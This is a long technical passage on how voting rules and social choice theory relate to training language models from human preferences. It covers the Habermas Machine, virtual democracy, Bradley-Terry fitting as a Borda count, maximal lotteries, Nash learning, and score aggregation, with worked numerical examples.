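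Arrow's theorem applies only to choices among three or more responses. With two, a simple majority meets all the conditions. Even with three or more, majority voting gives a consistent ranking on some sets of ballots. For example, suppose the responses form a line from bluntest to gentlest, and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from their favourite point on the line. Majorities then cannot form a cycle if the number of annotators is odd. The theorem also does not cover rules that use scores that are comparable across annotators, or rules such as maximal lotteries, which can choose between responses at random. It does not imply that all rules are equally bad, because they break independence in different ways and on different ballots.

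### Predicted ballots in the Habermas Machine

Most training pipelines never count ballots explicitly, but an AI system called the Habermas Machine does. Google DeepMind built it to write statements that people with opposing political views could endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

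The participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 16 draft statements for the group. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The Schulze method was then applied to the predicted rankings to pick one draft.

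The system repeated this process to produce four statements. The participants ranked these themselves, and the system again used the Schulze method to count the rankings. The participants then criticised the winning statement, the system wrote revised statements, and the group voted again. An online explainer, *Habermas Machine*, gives two reasons for choosing the Schulze method: it resists tactical ranking, and near-duplicate statements do not split the vote, which matters when one model writes all the drafts.

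To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to write statements for the other five. These mediators had instructions and the promise of a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators' statements, and length affected the rankings. When the researchers controlled for length, participants' reported agreement was still higher for the machine's statements.

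In the main experiments, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of the question. Agreement rose by about 8 points after the discussion, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged in the rounds that human mediators won, so the method of mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine.

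The researchers also checked whether counting the rankings left minority opinions underrepresented. On average, 29% of a group held the minority position. In an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar levels of endorsement and a similar rise in agreement.

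In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers report that the simulated election contributed more to participants' endorsement than any other part of the system. The tests behind this finding removed the whole election, so they do not show whether Schulze worked better than Borda would have.

The same paper describes several weaknesses. The predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, and the voting rule cannot correct these errors. Showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them fix mistakes could help. The system also did nothing to vary the drafts beyond preventing exact repeats, and a voting rule cannot select a minority's position if no draft expresses it. With much larger groups, aiming for endorsement might produce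 short, bland statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, then seeking agreement between tables and finally between clusters of tables.

Other critics object to the goal itself. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private, and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. He also points out that a language model proposed the questions and the designers removed risky ones, so participants had no say in what to discuss. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. These are strong reasons against replacing a citizens' assembly with the machine. They matter less when it is used to choose between drafts, although a statement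 that everybody can accept may still leave the disagreement unresolved.

### Virtual democracy

The Habermas Machine collects new opinions from people on every question. *Virtual democracy* instead learns a lasting model of each person's preferences and uses the models' predictions as votes on questions those people have never seen.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to choose between two outcomes of an accident involving a self-driving car. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices, an average of 14 each. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, combined these into one summary model, and used it to rank whatever options a car might face.

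With this design the voting rule hardly matters. The summary model gives each option a typical value plus random noise with the same spread for every option. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest typical value then wins, or ties for first, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot. Such rules include plurality, Borda and Copeland. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other conditions under which many well-known rules agree.

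The proof relies on a kind of symmetry in the summary model, where any ranking that puts the better option above the worse one is at least as likely as the same ranking with those two swapped. The five annotators' ballots lack this symmetry. Three annotators rank A, B, C and none ranks B, A, C, which favours A, but two rank B, C, A and none ranks A, C, B, which favours B. The rules agree about the self-driving car because the summary step has already replaced the disagreeing people with a single noisy voter, so the decision about whose view prevails is made before the vote.

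Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, kept a separate model for each voter. They worked with a non-profit that decides which food pantry or housing authority receives each food donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance and when they last received a donation. For each new donation, every voter's model ranks hundreds of recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The four groups decided how much weight each group should have. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

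The models predicted about 90% of individual comparisons correctly, so the voting rule has to tolerate errors in the ballots. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which rules give the same result on predicted ballots as on true ones. They proved that if the true Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that Borda gives a different result shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Copeland, Kemeny and Schulze have no such guarantee, because with some sets of ballots, prediction errors will probably reverse the order of two options even when the true majority is large and there are many voters.

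A larger version of the running example shows why. Suppose 60 people rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. The models reverse neighbouring responses 25% of the time and the top and bottom responses 5% of the time. A and B are neighbours on the 60 ballots, so 15 of those people wrongly appear to prefer B. A and B are at opposite ends of the other 40 ballots, so only two of those people wrongly appear to prefer A. A beats B by 60 to 40 on the true ballots but loses by 47 to 53 on the predicted ones. Adding more voters of the same kinds makes the wrong result more certain. Borda puts B first either way, by 140 points to 120 on the true ballots and 128 to 114 on the predicted ones.

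This argument is about stability, not about which winner is better. If the developer wants the response that most people prefer, Borda reliably gives the wrong answer here. The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent, so Borda will not remove a bias they all share, such as one towards longer responses.

The Habermas Machine also counts predicted ballots, but with one of the less stable rules. Its designers chose that rule because near-duplicate drafts can distort a Borda count, a problem that doesn't arise with food pantries, which are distinct organisations. People rank the machine's finalists themselves, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes reducing people's involvement by having AI agents deliberate for them, on the grounds that human attention limits how many people can take part.

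### Turning a collective ranking into training data

A developer who has counted the ballots can use the result in three ways. The simplest is to train the system to imitate the winner. The Habermas Machine's drafting model learned to imitate statements that participants had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality, rather than election winners. Imitating the winner discards the rest of the ranking, so a response that won by 3 to 2 has the same effect as a unanimous choice.

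The developer can instead split the collective ranking into ordered pairs for a reward model or for DPO. Unlike the pairs in the annotators' own ballots, these pairs omit disagreement. A collective ranking of A, B, C yields only the pair that puts A above B, even though two of the five ballots put B above A. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from pairs from individual people's rankings and took each person's written opinion as an input, so it could learn that one participant would prefer A and another B. The election then settled the conflict.

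The third option is to give each response a number and use it as a reward. Each response in the example is in ten comparisons, two on each ballot. Dividing its Borda points by ten gives the share it won, which is 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. Dividing Copeland wins by two gives 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. If the starting system writes A and B equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, training on the Borda numbers produces a system that writes B about 2.7 times as often as A. Training on the Copeland numbers produces one that writes A about 148 times as often as B. A voting rule is designed to put responses in order, and nothing in the Copeland rule justifies a gap that large, so the developer has to choose the scale as well as the rule. In ordinary reward-model training both choices are implicit, and under some conditions the resulting order matches Borda's.

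### Recounting the same ballots

Once a developer has ranked ballots, counting them again under other rules costs almost nothing. It shows how often the choice of rule affects the result. Leaving out one annotator at a time shows how often the result depends on a single person. For the running example, the recount gives these winners:

| Rule | All five ballots | Without one of the three who rank A first | Without one of the two who rank B first |
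|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A and B tie | A |
| Instant runoff | A | A and B tie | A |
| Borda | B | B | A |
| Copeland | A | B | A |
| Kemeny | A | A and B tie | A |
| Schulze | A | A and B tie | A |

Five of the six rules select A, but that is weak evidence for A, because all five select any response that a majority ranks first. Comparing Borda with the other rules is more useful. Borda and Copeland disagree on the full set of ballots but agree if any one annotator's ballot is removed. With so few ballots, the result depends as much on which annotators were working that day as on the rule, so the sensible next step is to collect more rankings for this prompt.

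Checking whether voting rules disagree requires several complete rankings of the same responses, which most of the InstructGPT data did not have. A developer without these rankings could collect extra ones for a random sample of prompts and report the share on which the rules disagree. If the rules still disagree after more people have voted, the developer has to choose between majority support and broad acceptability. Making that choice before counting is better, because a developer who has seen the winners can pick the rule that selects their own favourite.

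## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and rankings

Fitting a reward model to comparisons settles disagreements among annotators without an explicit vote. Under fairly general conditions, it settles them the same way a Borda count would, even if the developers did not choose that rule.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a reward r and turns any two rewards into the chance that an annotator prefers response i to response j:

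P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)] = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so one response's reward can be set to 0 as a reference point.

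Fitting means finding the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice the training algorithm minimises a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(r of the chosen response − r of the rejected response)

A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. The loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

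The five ranked ballots in the running example contain 15 comparisons, five for each pair. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | Share of annotators | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although three out of five prefer A. More data would not help, since 500 annotators with opinions in the same proportions would produce the same rewards. No three rewards can match these proportions. To match the narrow majority for A over B, A's reward must be slightly higher than B's, and to match the unanimous preference for B over C, B's reward must be far higher than C's. The model would then predict that almost everyone prefers A to C, but only 60% do.

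After training with a drift penalty β of 0.1, a system that used to write A and B equally often would write B more than 20 times as often as A.

### Whole rankings, and rankings split into pairs

The *Plackett-Luce model* extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses:

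P(A, B, C) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)] × exp(r_B) / [exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)]

With only two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Developers often skip this model and split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs into one pool made the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several closely related pairs. They instead kept all the pairs from each ranking in one training step and averaged the loss over them, so that a ranking of nine responses did not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

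Because the pairs from one ranking overlap, they are worth less than the same number of separate comparisons. Suppose that K responses are about equally good, so that their order is random. The number of others that a given response beats then has a variance of (K² − 1)/12, compared with (K − 1)/4 if a coin toss settled each pair separately. The first variance is (K + 1)/3 times the second, so each pair from the ranking is worth 3/(K + 1) of a separate comparison. The six pairs from a ranking of four are worth 3.6 separate comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are worth 10.8.

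Most of that shortfall comes from the ranking itself rather than from splitting it into pairs. If annotators rank as the Plackett-Luce model describes, fitting that model directly extracts as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons from a ranking of four responses and 12.3 from a ranking of nine. Splitting therefore loses about 6% of the information in a ranking of four and about 12% in a ranking of nine, but it still leads to the right rewards with enough data. Treating the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent judgements is a more serious mistake, because it makes the margins of error look a little over half their true size.

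When annotators truly disagree, neither Bradley-Terry nor Plackett-Luce describes their preferences accurately, and the two models can give different scores. In the running example, Plackett-Luce gives scores of about 1.29 for B, 0.80 for A and 0 for C. It predicts that 38% of annotators prefer A to B, which is even further from the true share than the Bradley-Terry prediction.

### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

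*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation of this fitting method to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The proof assumes that the data show the true share pᵢⱼ of annotators who prefer i to j, that every pair counts equally, and that each response has its own reward, which can take any value.

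**Step 1.** The loss on the pair i and j, averaged over annotators, changes with rᵢ at the rate σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − pᵢⱼ, which is the predicted share minus the actual share.

**Step 2.** At the best fit, no small change in rᵢ can reduce the total loss, so these differences must add up to zero over all the other responses j:

Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σ pᵢⱼ

The right-hand side is the Borda score of i divided by the number of annotators. For A in the example, the equation is 0.42 + 0.78 = 0.6 + 0.6.

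**Step 3.** Add ½ to both sides, as if i also competed against itself and won half the time. The left-hand side is now f(rᵢ), where

f(t) = σ(t − r₁) + σ(t − r₂) + … + σ(t − r_K)

This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

Step 2 also explains why all three predictions in the example are off by 18 points. The errors for each response have to cancel, and with three responses this is only possible if the errors are equal in size and form a cycle. In the example, more people than predicted prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single reward for each response cannot represent this cyclic part of the annotators' preferences, so the fit discards it.

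Real projects break all three assumptions to some degree. The assumption of equal counts is easy to overlook. If the developer shows annotators the pair A and B more than twice as often as either of the other two pairs, the fitted model ranks A first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Methods that save money by asking more often about close pairs can therefore change which response wins as well as how precise the estimates are. If some responses appear more often than others in every kind of pairing, the result is still a Borda count, but wins against the common responses count for more.

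A fit may also have no finite solution. If everybody prefers one response to all the others, raising its reward always improves the fit, so the reward grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. This adds λrᵢ to the left-hand side in step 3. The added term also rises with the reward, so the rewards still rank the responses in Borda order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the penalised rewards are the only solution to a set of equations in the responses' average win rates.

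The last assumption fails most often. A neural network cannot set each response's reward independently, because changing its parameters to fit one response also shifts the rewards of others. The order it learns may then differ from the Borda ranking, sometimes even where annotators are unanimous.

DPO minimises the same loss, so the theorem applies to it too. Training multiplies a response's probability by a larger factor if its Borda score is higher, but a response with a high score can remain rare if the starting system almost never produced it.

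### Reducing each pair to its majority label

The rule changes if the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that fitting Bradley-Terry to these labels ranks responses by the Copeland rule. This follows from the proof above because every share over one half becomes 1 and every share under one half becomes 0. The sum on the right-hand side of step 2 is then the number of majority contests that the response wins.

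In the running example, the labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, so A comes first. The labels leave out the sizes of the majorities. A beat B by three votes to two and B beat C by five to nothing, but both results enter the data as a certain win. Because all the labels fit a single order, the rewards grow without limit unless a penalty is added. With λ = 0.1 and one label per pair, the rewards are about 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. With λ = 0.01, the gaps between A and B and between B and C are about 3.4. The annotators therefore determine only which of A and B gets the higher reward, while the size of the gap depends on the penalty, which the developer picked for technical reasons.

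Even with the smaller gap of 1.76 and β = 0.1, a single vote leads the trained system to write A more than 40 million times as often as B.

Xiao and colleagues recommend majority labels when several people judge each pair, because a Condorcet winner then always gets the highest reward. They argue that ordinary RLHF has this property in practice because developers usually pay for only one judgement per pair, which makes every share in the data 0 or 1. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

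The proof is correct, but with only one label per pair, the "majority" is a single annotator's choice. Suppose one of the five annotators, chosen at random for each pair, judges each pair in the example. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and the rewards are equal. So B wins slightly more often than A, even though a majority of the five annotators prefers A to each of the other responses. A network trained on many similar prompts will also average over these randomly chosen labels, which brings back something like the 60/40 split and therefore something like the Borda order.

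The choice between pooled votes and majority labels depends partly on why annotators disagree. If one response is better and they disagree only because of random errors, both methods should produce the same ranking given enough data, but a majority label records less information. Suppose each annotator picks the better response 60% of the time. A majority of five then picks it only 68% of the time, yet the label looks as certain as a unanimous one. Recording a three-to-two vote at least gives the reward model evidence that the responses are close.

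If the annotators want different things, pooled votes favour responses that few people rank low. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Majority labels avoid that bias but discard the minority's votes. Keeping every vote seems the better default, since a developer can turn votes into majority labels later but can't recover the votes from the labels. Majority labels make sense for a developer who has decided on majority rule and has enough votes per pair to know what the majority thinks, but that developer still needs another way to set the size of the reward gaps.

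A different loss function can also make the choice of voting rule explicit. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed losses that correspond to the Copeland and Kemeny rules. Counting majority wins is a step function, and training by small adjustments does not work on a step function, so their losses replace it with a smooth curve. A steeper curve brings the result closer to the intended rule but makes training less stable.

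### Hidden context

The Borda theorem does not depend on why annotators' answers differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, which therefore has to average over it. Hidden context includes who the annotator is, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and the instructions the annotator was following.

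Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer families. If these customers make up 80% of the annotators and β = 0.1, a system that used to write a response about the grant as often as an alternative would end up writing it about a millionth as often as the alternative. The majority gains slightly more relevant answers, while some of the minority may never learn how they could pay for college.

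A reward model given the student's income could recommend the grant to those who need it. When that information is unavailable, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should at least show that something is missing. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible rewards with probabilities, instead of one number.

The running example shows how comparisons can reveal such a range. A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, although B is clearly better than C. An ordinary response would do better against the weaker opponent. If a response's win rate hardly depends on its opponent, some people probably love it and others hate it. Suppose A's reward is 5 60% of the time and 1 otherwise, while B's is always 4 and C's is always 2. These rewards reproduce all three shares exactly, which is impossible if each response has a single fixed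 reward.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators were told to prefer helpful responses and others harmless ones. The combined data don't include which instructions applied to each comparison. The method still detected the conflict, by giving wide score ranges to responses on which the two aims disagreed. This is useful against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a system break its safety rules, because many of them create a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When each response was scored by the low end of its range, the reward model was much less likely to score the jailbroken answer higher.

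The method is limited because comparisons show how often A beats B but not by how much, so a reward of 50 in place of 5 would fit the example equally well. With a single pair of responses, even the width of the range is unknown, because a divided population and an indifferent one produce the same votes. Training still needs one number per response. A developer who uses the low end of the range would choose B in the example, because A's low end is 1. This gives extra weight to the most dissatisfied people, which may be appropriate for safety but not for questions of taste.

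### Choosing by lottery

The remaining approach uses the comparisons directly instead of assigning a reward to each response. It can be explained as a game in which two players each secretly name a response, and a randomly chosen annotator says which is better. Players may choose their responses at random, with any probabilities they like. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities with which a player wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries as a voting rule in 1965, and a theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that at least one exists.

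If there is a Condorcet winner, the best strategy is to name it every time. In the running example the maximal lottery therefore chooses A with certainty.

The interesting case is a cycle. Take the nine annotators from the discussion of voting rules, of whom four rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming each response. A player who uses a maximal lottery here breaks even whatever the opponent names:

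- If the opponent names A, the player gains 1 vote with C and loses 3 with B, so c = 3b.
- If the opponent names B, the player gains 3 with A and loses 5 with C, so 3a = 5c.
- If the opponent names C, the player gains 5 with B and loses 1 with A, so a = 5b.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets 5/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 3/9. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If all three margins are equal, each response gets 1/3.

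The lottery picks C three times as often as B, even though A and B tie for first place on the Borda count with 10 points each and C has only 7. This happens because C is the only response that beats A. The lottery protects a system from losing to a rival system overall, but it is less clear that chatbot users want this.

The lottery also has Arrow's problem with irrelevant alternatives. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) describes three voters choosing between two options. Two of them prefer the first option, so the lottery always picks it. Adding a third option creates a symmetrical cycle, which raises the second option's chance of being picked from zero to one third, even though no voter has changed their view of the original two.

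According to Xiao and colleagues, the chance of a cycle in the majority preferences of just three annotators approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes this growth to the number of annotators instead. That seems to be a mistake, because with three responses and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off near 9% as the number of annotators grows. Even when a large set of responses contains a cycle, the cycle is harmless if one response beats all the others.

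### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can produce far too many responses to list in a table, so training has to approximate the lottery. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a *preference model*. This takes two responses to a prompt and returns the chance that a person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. The language model then plays the game against versions of itself, and training makes it more likely to write responses that beat what those versions write. The target is the system π that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

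choose π to maximise the minimum, over all rival systems π′, of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the chance that people prefer a response by π to one by π′. With a fixed prompt and no drift penalty, this target is exactly a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports experiments in which this approach followed majority preferences and handled cycles and irrelevant alternatives better than standard RLHF.

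The method takes more computation, since scoring 64 responses takes 64 uses of a reward model, while comparing every pair of them takes 2,016 uses of a preference model. It also limits the influence of strong preferences, because an annotator can contribute at most a certain win. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, illustrates the difference with three AI models that learn from separate groups of people and from one another. One model, with a quarter of the influence, scores the first response at 6 and the second at 0. The other two, with the rest of the influence, score the first at 0 and the second at 1. Adding up rewards favours the first response, by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Counting comparisons favours the second. The first model's strong preference adds at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 above an even split, while the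 other two models favour the second response 73% of the time, which adds 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 in the other direction.

A lottery also fails to represent minorities, even though it uses chance. It mixes responses only when majorities conflict with each other. In the running example it always selects A, so the two annotators who rank A last always get their least preferred response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) criticises existing methods for favouring widely held opinions in this way, and proposes one that represents groups in proportion to their size. Xiao and colleagues consider a simpler standard, under which a system should write two responses 60% and 40% of the time if annotators split 60/40 between them. Ordinary RLHF does this for two responses if β is 1 and the starting system writes both equally often. For more than two responses, they prove that the probabilities can match the split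 on every pair only if the Bradley-Terry model fits the population exactly, which it does not for A, B and C.

### What the drift penalty changes

The equivalences with Borda and with maximal lotteries apply to training with no effective limit on drift, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes clear, but actual training nearly always has such a limit. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) proves that the penalty that limits drift improves the formal properties of the maximal lottery, which it calls the von Neumann winner, but that the Borda count still fails important tests with the penalty included. The paper treats this as a reason to prefer methods like Nash learning to standard RLHF.

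A small example suggests why a penalty might help. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and the starting system writes both equally often. Without a penalty, the lottery writes only B at p = 49% and only A at p = 51%, so changing two votes in a hundred can reverse the system's behaviour. With the penalty, the odds of writing A are exp((p − ½)/β). At β = 0.1, the same change in p moves the probability of writing A smoothly from 47.5% to 52.5%. Halpern and colleagues also note that the penalised game has exactly one solution. The original game can have several when there are ties.

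The penalty can also change which response wins. Vojnović gives the solution of the penalised game as

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

where R(y) is the chance that y beats a response written by π itself. Because π appears on both sides, a computer has to find it by repeated adjustment. For the running example, with a starting system that writes A, B and C equally often, the solutions are:

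| Drift penalty β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |

B overtakes A once β exceeds about 0.43, because under a strong penalty the system still writes C fairly often, and B does much better than A against C. When the penalty is extremely strong, each response is compared only with what the starting system writes, and the chance of beating a random response from a fixed set is a Borda score. A developer who uses Nash learning to follow majorities, but sets a strong drift penalty to keep training stable, may therefore end up with the Borda winner.

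## Counting scores

When several annotators have scored the same responses, a developer can combine the scores with simple arithmetic. The choice of method matters, and each method assumes something about how one person's 4 relates to another's.

### Means, approvals and medians

*Score voting* picks the response with the highest mean score. In the running example:

A: (3 × 5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 3.4
B: (3 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 5 = 4.4
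C: (3 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 1.8

Three of the five annotators prefer A, but B wins because those three prefer A by only one point each, while the other two prefer B by four points each. With two options, score voting is a majority vote in which each person's weight is the gap between their two scores. A gets a total weight of 3 × 1 = 3, and B gets 2 × 4 = 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that supports such weights. If people have different stakes, total satisfaction is highest when each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake.

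*Approval voting* lets each annotator approve as many responses as they like and picks the one with the most approvals. A thumbs-up button collects these votes. B won the approval vote earlier because the annotators approved everything they would score 4 or 5. If they approve only what they would score 5, A wins by three approvals to two. The winner therefore depends on the lowest score each annotator would approve, which a thumbs-up button lets them choose for themselves.

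*Highest-median rules* pick the response whose middle score is highest. The best known is *majority judgment*, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed for elections. Voters give each candidate a grade such as "excellent" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If two candidates tie, the rule removes one median grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating until they differ. In the running example, A's scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a median of 5, and B's scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 have a median of 4, so A wins.

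The median ignores how far the other scores lie from it. If the two annotators who gave A a 1 had given it a 4, its median would still be 5, but its mean would rise to 4.6 and overtake B's. This protects the result from a few extreme or exaggerated scores. In the example, though, it also discards the strong objections of two people in five. A median can even reject a response that nearly everybody prefers, as with P and Q here:

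| | Scores from five annotators, in the same order | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Q | 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.6 | 3 |

Four of the five annotators score Q above P, and P has the higher median.

### Why Arrow's theorem does not cover scores

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that start from rankings. Score voting, which starts from numbers, meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for numbers. Mean scores always form a consistent ranking, a unanimous preference always prevails, no voter is a dictator, and the order of A and B depends only on the scores for A and B.

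This escape works only if scores mean something between people as well as within one person. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility returns if each person's scores have meaningful gaps but no common scale. In that case, multiplying one annotator's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, must never change the result, and no acceptable rule passes that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out which comparisons between people are enough to restore a workable rule. Applied to annotation, with everyone scoring every response, they are:

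| Way of counting | What must mean the same for everyone |
|---|---|
| Mean score | The size of one step on the scale |
| Lowest score, or median score | Each grade on the scale |
| Number of approvals | The pass mark |

Comparing mean scores cancels out differences in leniency, but not differences in how widely people spread their scores. Suppose one step on the scale represents k times as much satisfaction for the three annotators who prefer A as for the two who prefer B. The weight behind A is then 3k, against 8 for B, so A is the better choice if k is more than 8/3, or about 2.7. The ballots alone cannot rule this out, but a developer can use them to report how unequal the annotators' scales would have to be to reverse the result, which is more informative than the means alone.

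Grades raise a similar problem because graders can apply different standards. In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau describes two job candidates who take the same two tests. Mr Easy gives a B for anything above 60%, while Ms Measly wants at least 85% for a B and gives a D for marks as high as 65%.

| | Easy's test | Measly's test |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, grade B | 88%, grade B |
| Jill | 89%, grade B | 64%, grade D |

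Jill has the higher total, 153 to 151, but Jack has the better grades. An employer who saw only the grades would choose Jack without knowing that the same graders had given Jill more marks.

Balinski and Laraki say that majority judgment overcomes Arrow's theorem, because a common language of grades lets voters judge each candidate separately. Morreau replies that this assumes the person counting the grades knows roughly where each grader draws the lines between them. Without that knowledge, a B and a C from one grader show only that the grader prefers the first item, which a ranking would also have shown. He proves that no rule can then meet Arrow's conditions and also guarantee that its verdicts match what the graders collectively think. His proof treats quality as infinitely fine-grained and without upper or lower limit. He admits this is psychologically unrealistic, but expects that weaker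 assumptions would be enough.

In most annotation projects, researchers know something about the standards people apply, but not everything. Labelling the steps of the scale, giving annotators shared examples and correcting for lenient or severe annotators all help make ratings more comparable. A modest difference in how people use the scale will not overturn a large gap between mean scores.

### What normalising brings back

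A developer who distrusts the scales may *normalise* each ballot, so that every annotator's favourite response gets 1, their least favourite gets 0, and the rest fall in between. In the running example this gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three annotators | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each of the two annotators | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 4.25 | 1 |

B still wins. But if we remove C, which has no chance of winning, normalising gives each annotator's favourite 1 and the other response 0, so A beats B by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The three annotators who prefer A see little difference between A and B. With C's low score included, normalising kept that gap small, but without C it stretches to the full length of the scale. Removing C doesn't change the raw means of A and B, which are 3.4 and 4.4.

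Standardising each ballot by its mean and spread produces the same reversal, and Morreau expects a similar problem when teachers grade on a curve. Normalising therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that using scores had made it possible to satisfy.

It also treats the distance between best and worst as equally important to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman to comparing people's welfare in this way. One person may be happy with cheap food while another is satisfied only by caviar, and it is not obviously fair to count them as equally satisfied when each gets what they want. In annotation, someone who finds all the responses about equally good would have as much influence as someone who thinks one of them is dangerous.

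Using the raw scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because annotators partly normalise in their heads. In the listening tests described earlier, people gave lower scores to some of the same sources when the worst ones were missing. Averaging a fixed set of scores meets Arrow's independence condition, but the whole process from opinion to mean may still violate it.

### Average satisfaction or the worst-off person

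The mean is one example of a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns several people's satisfaction into one number. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a whole family of them:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

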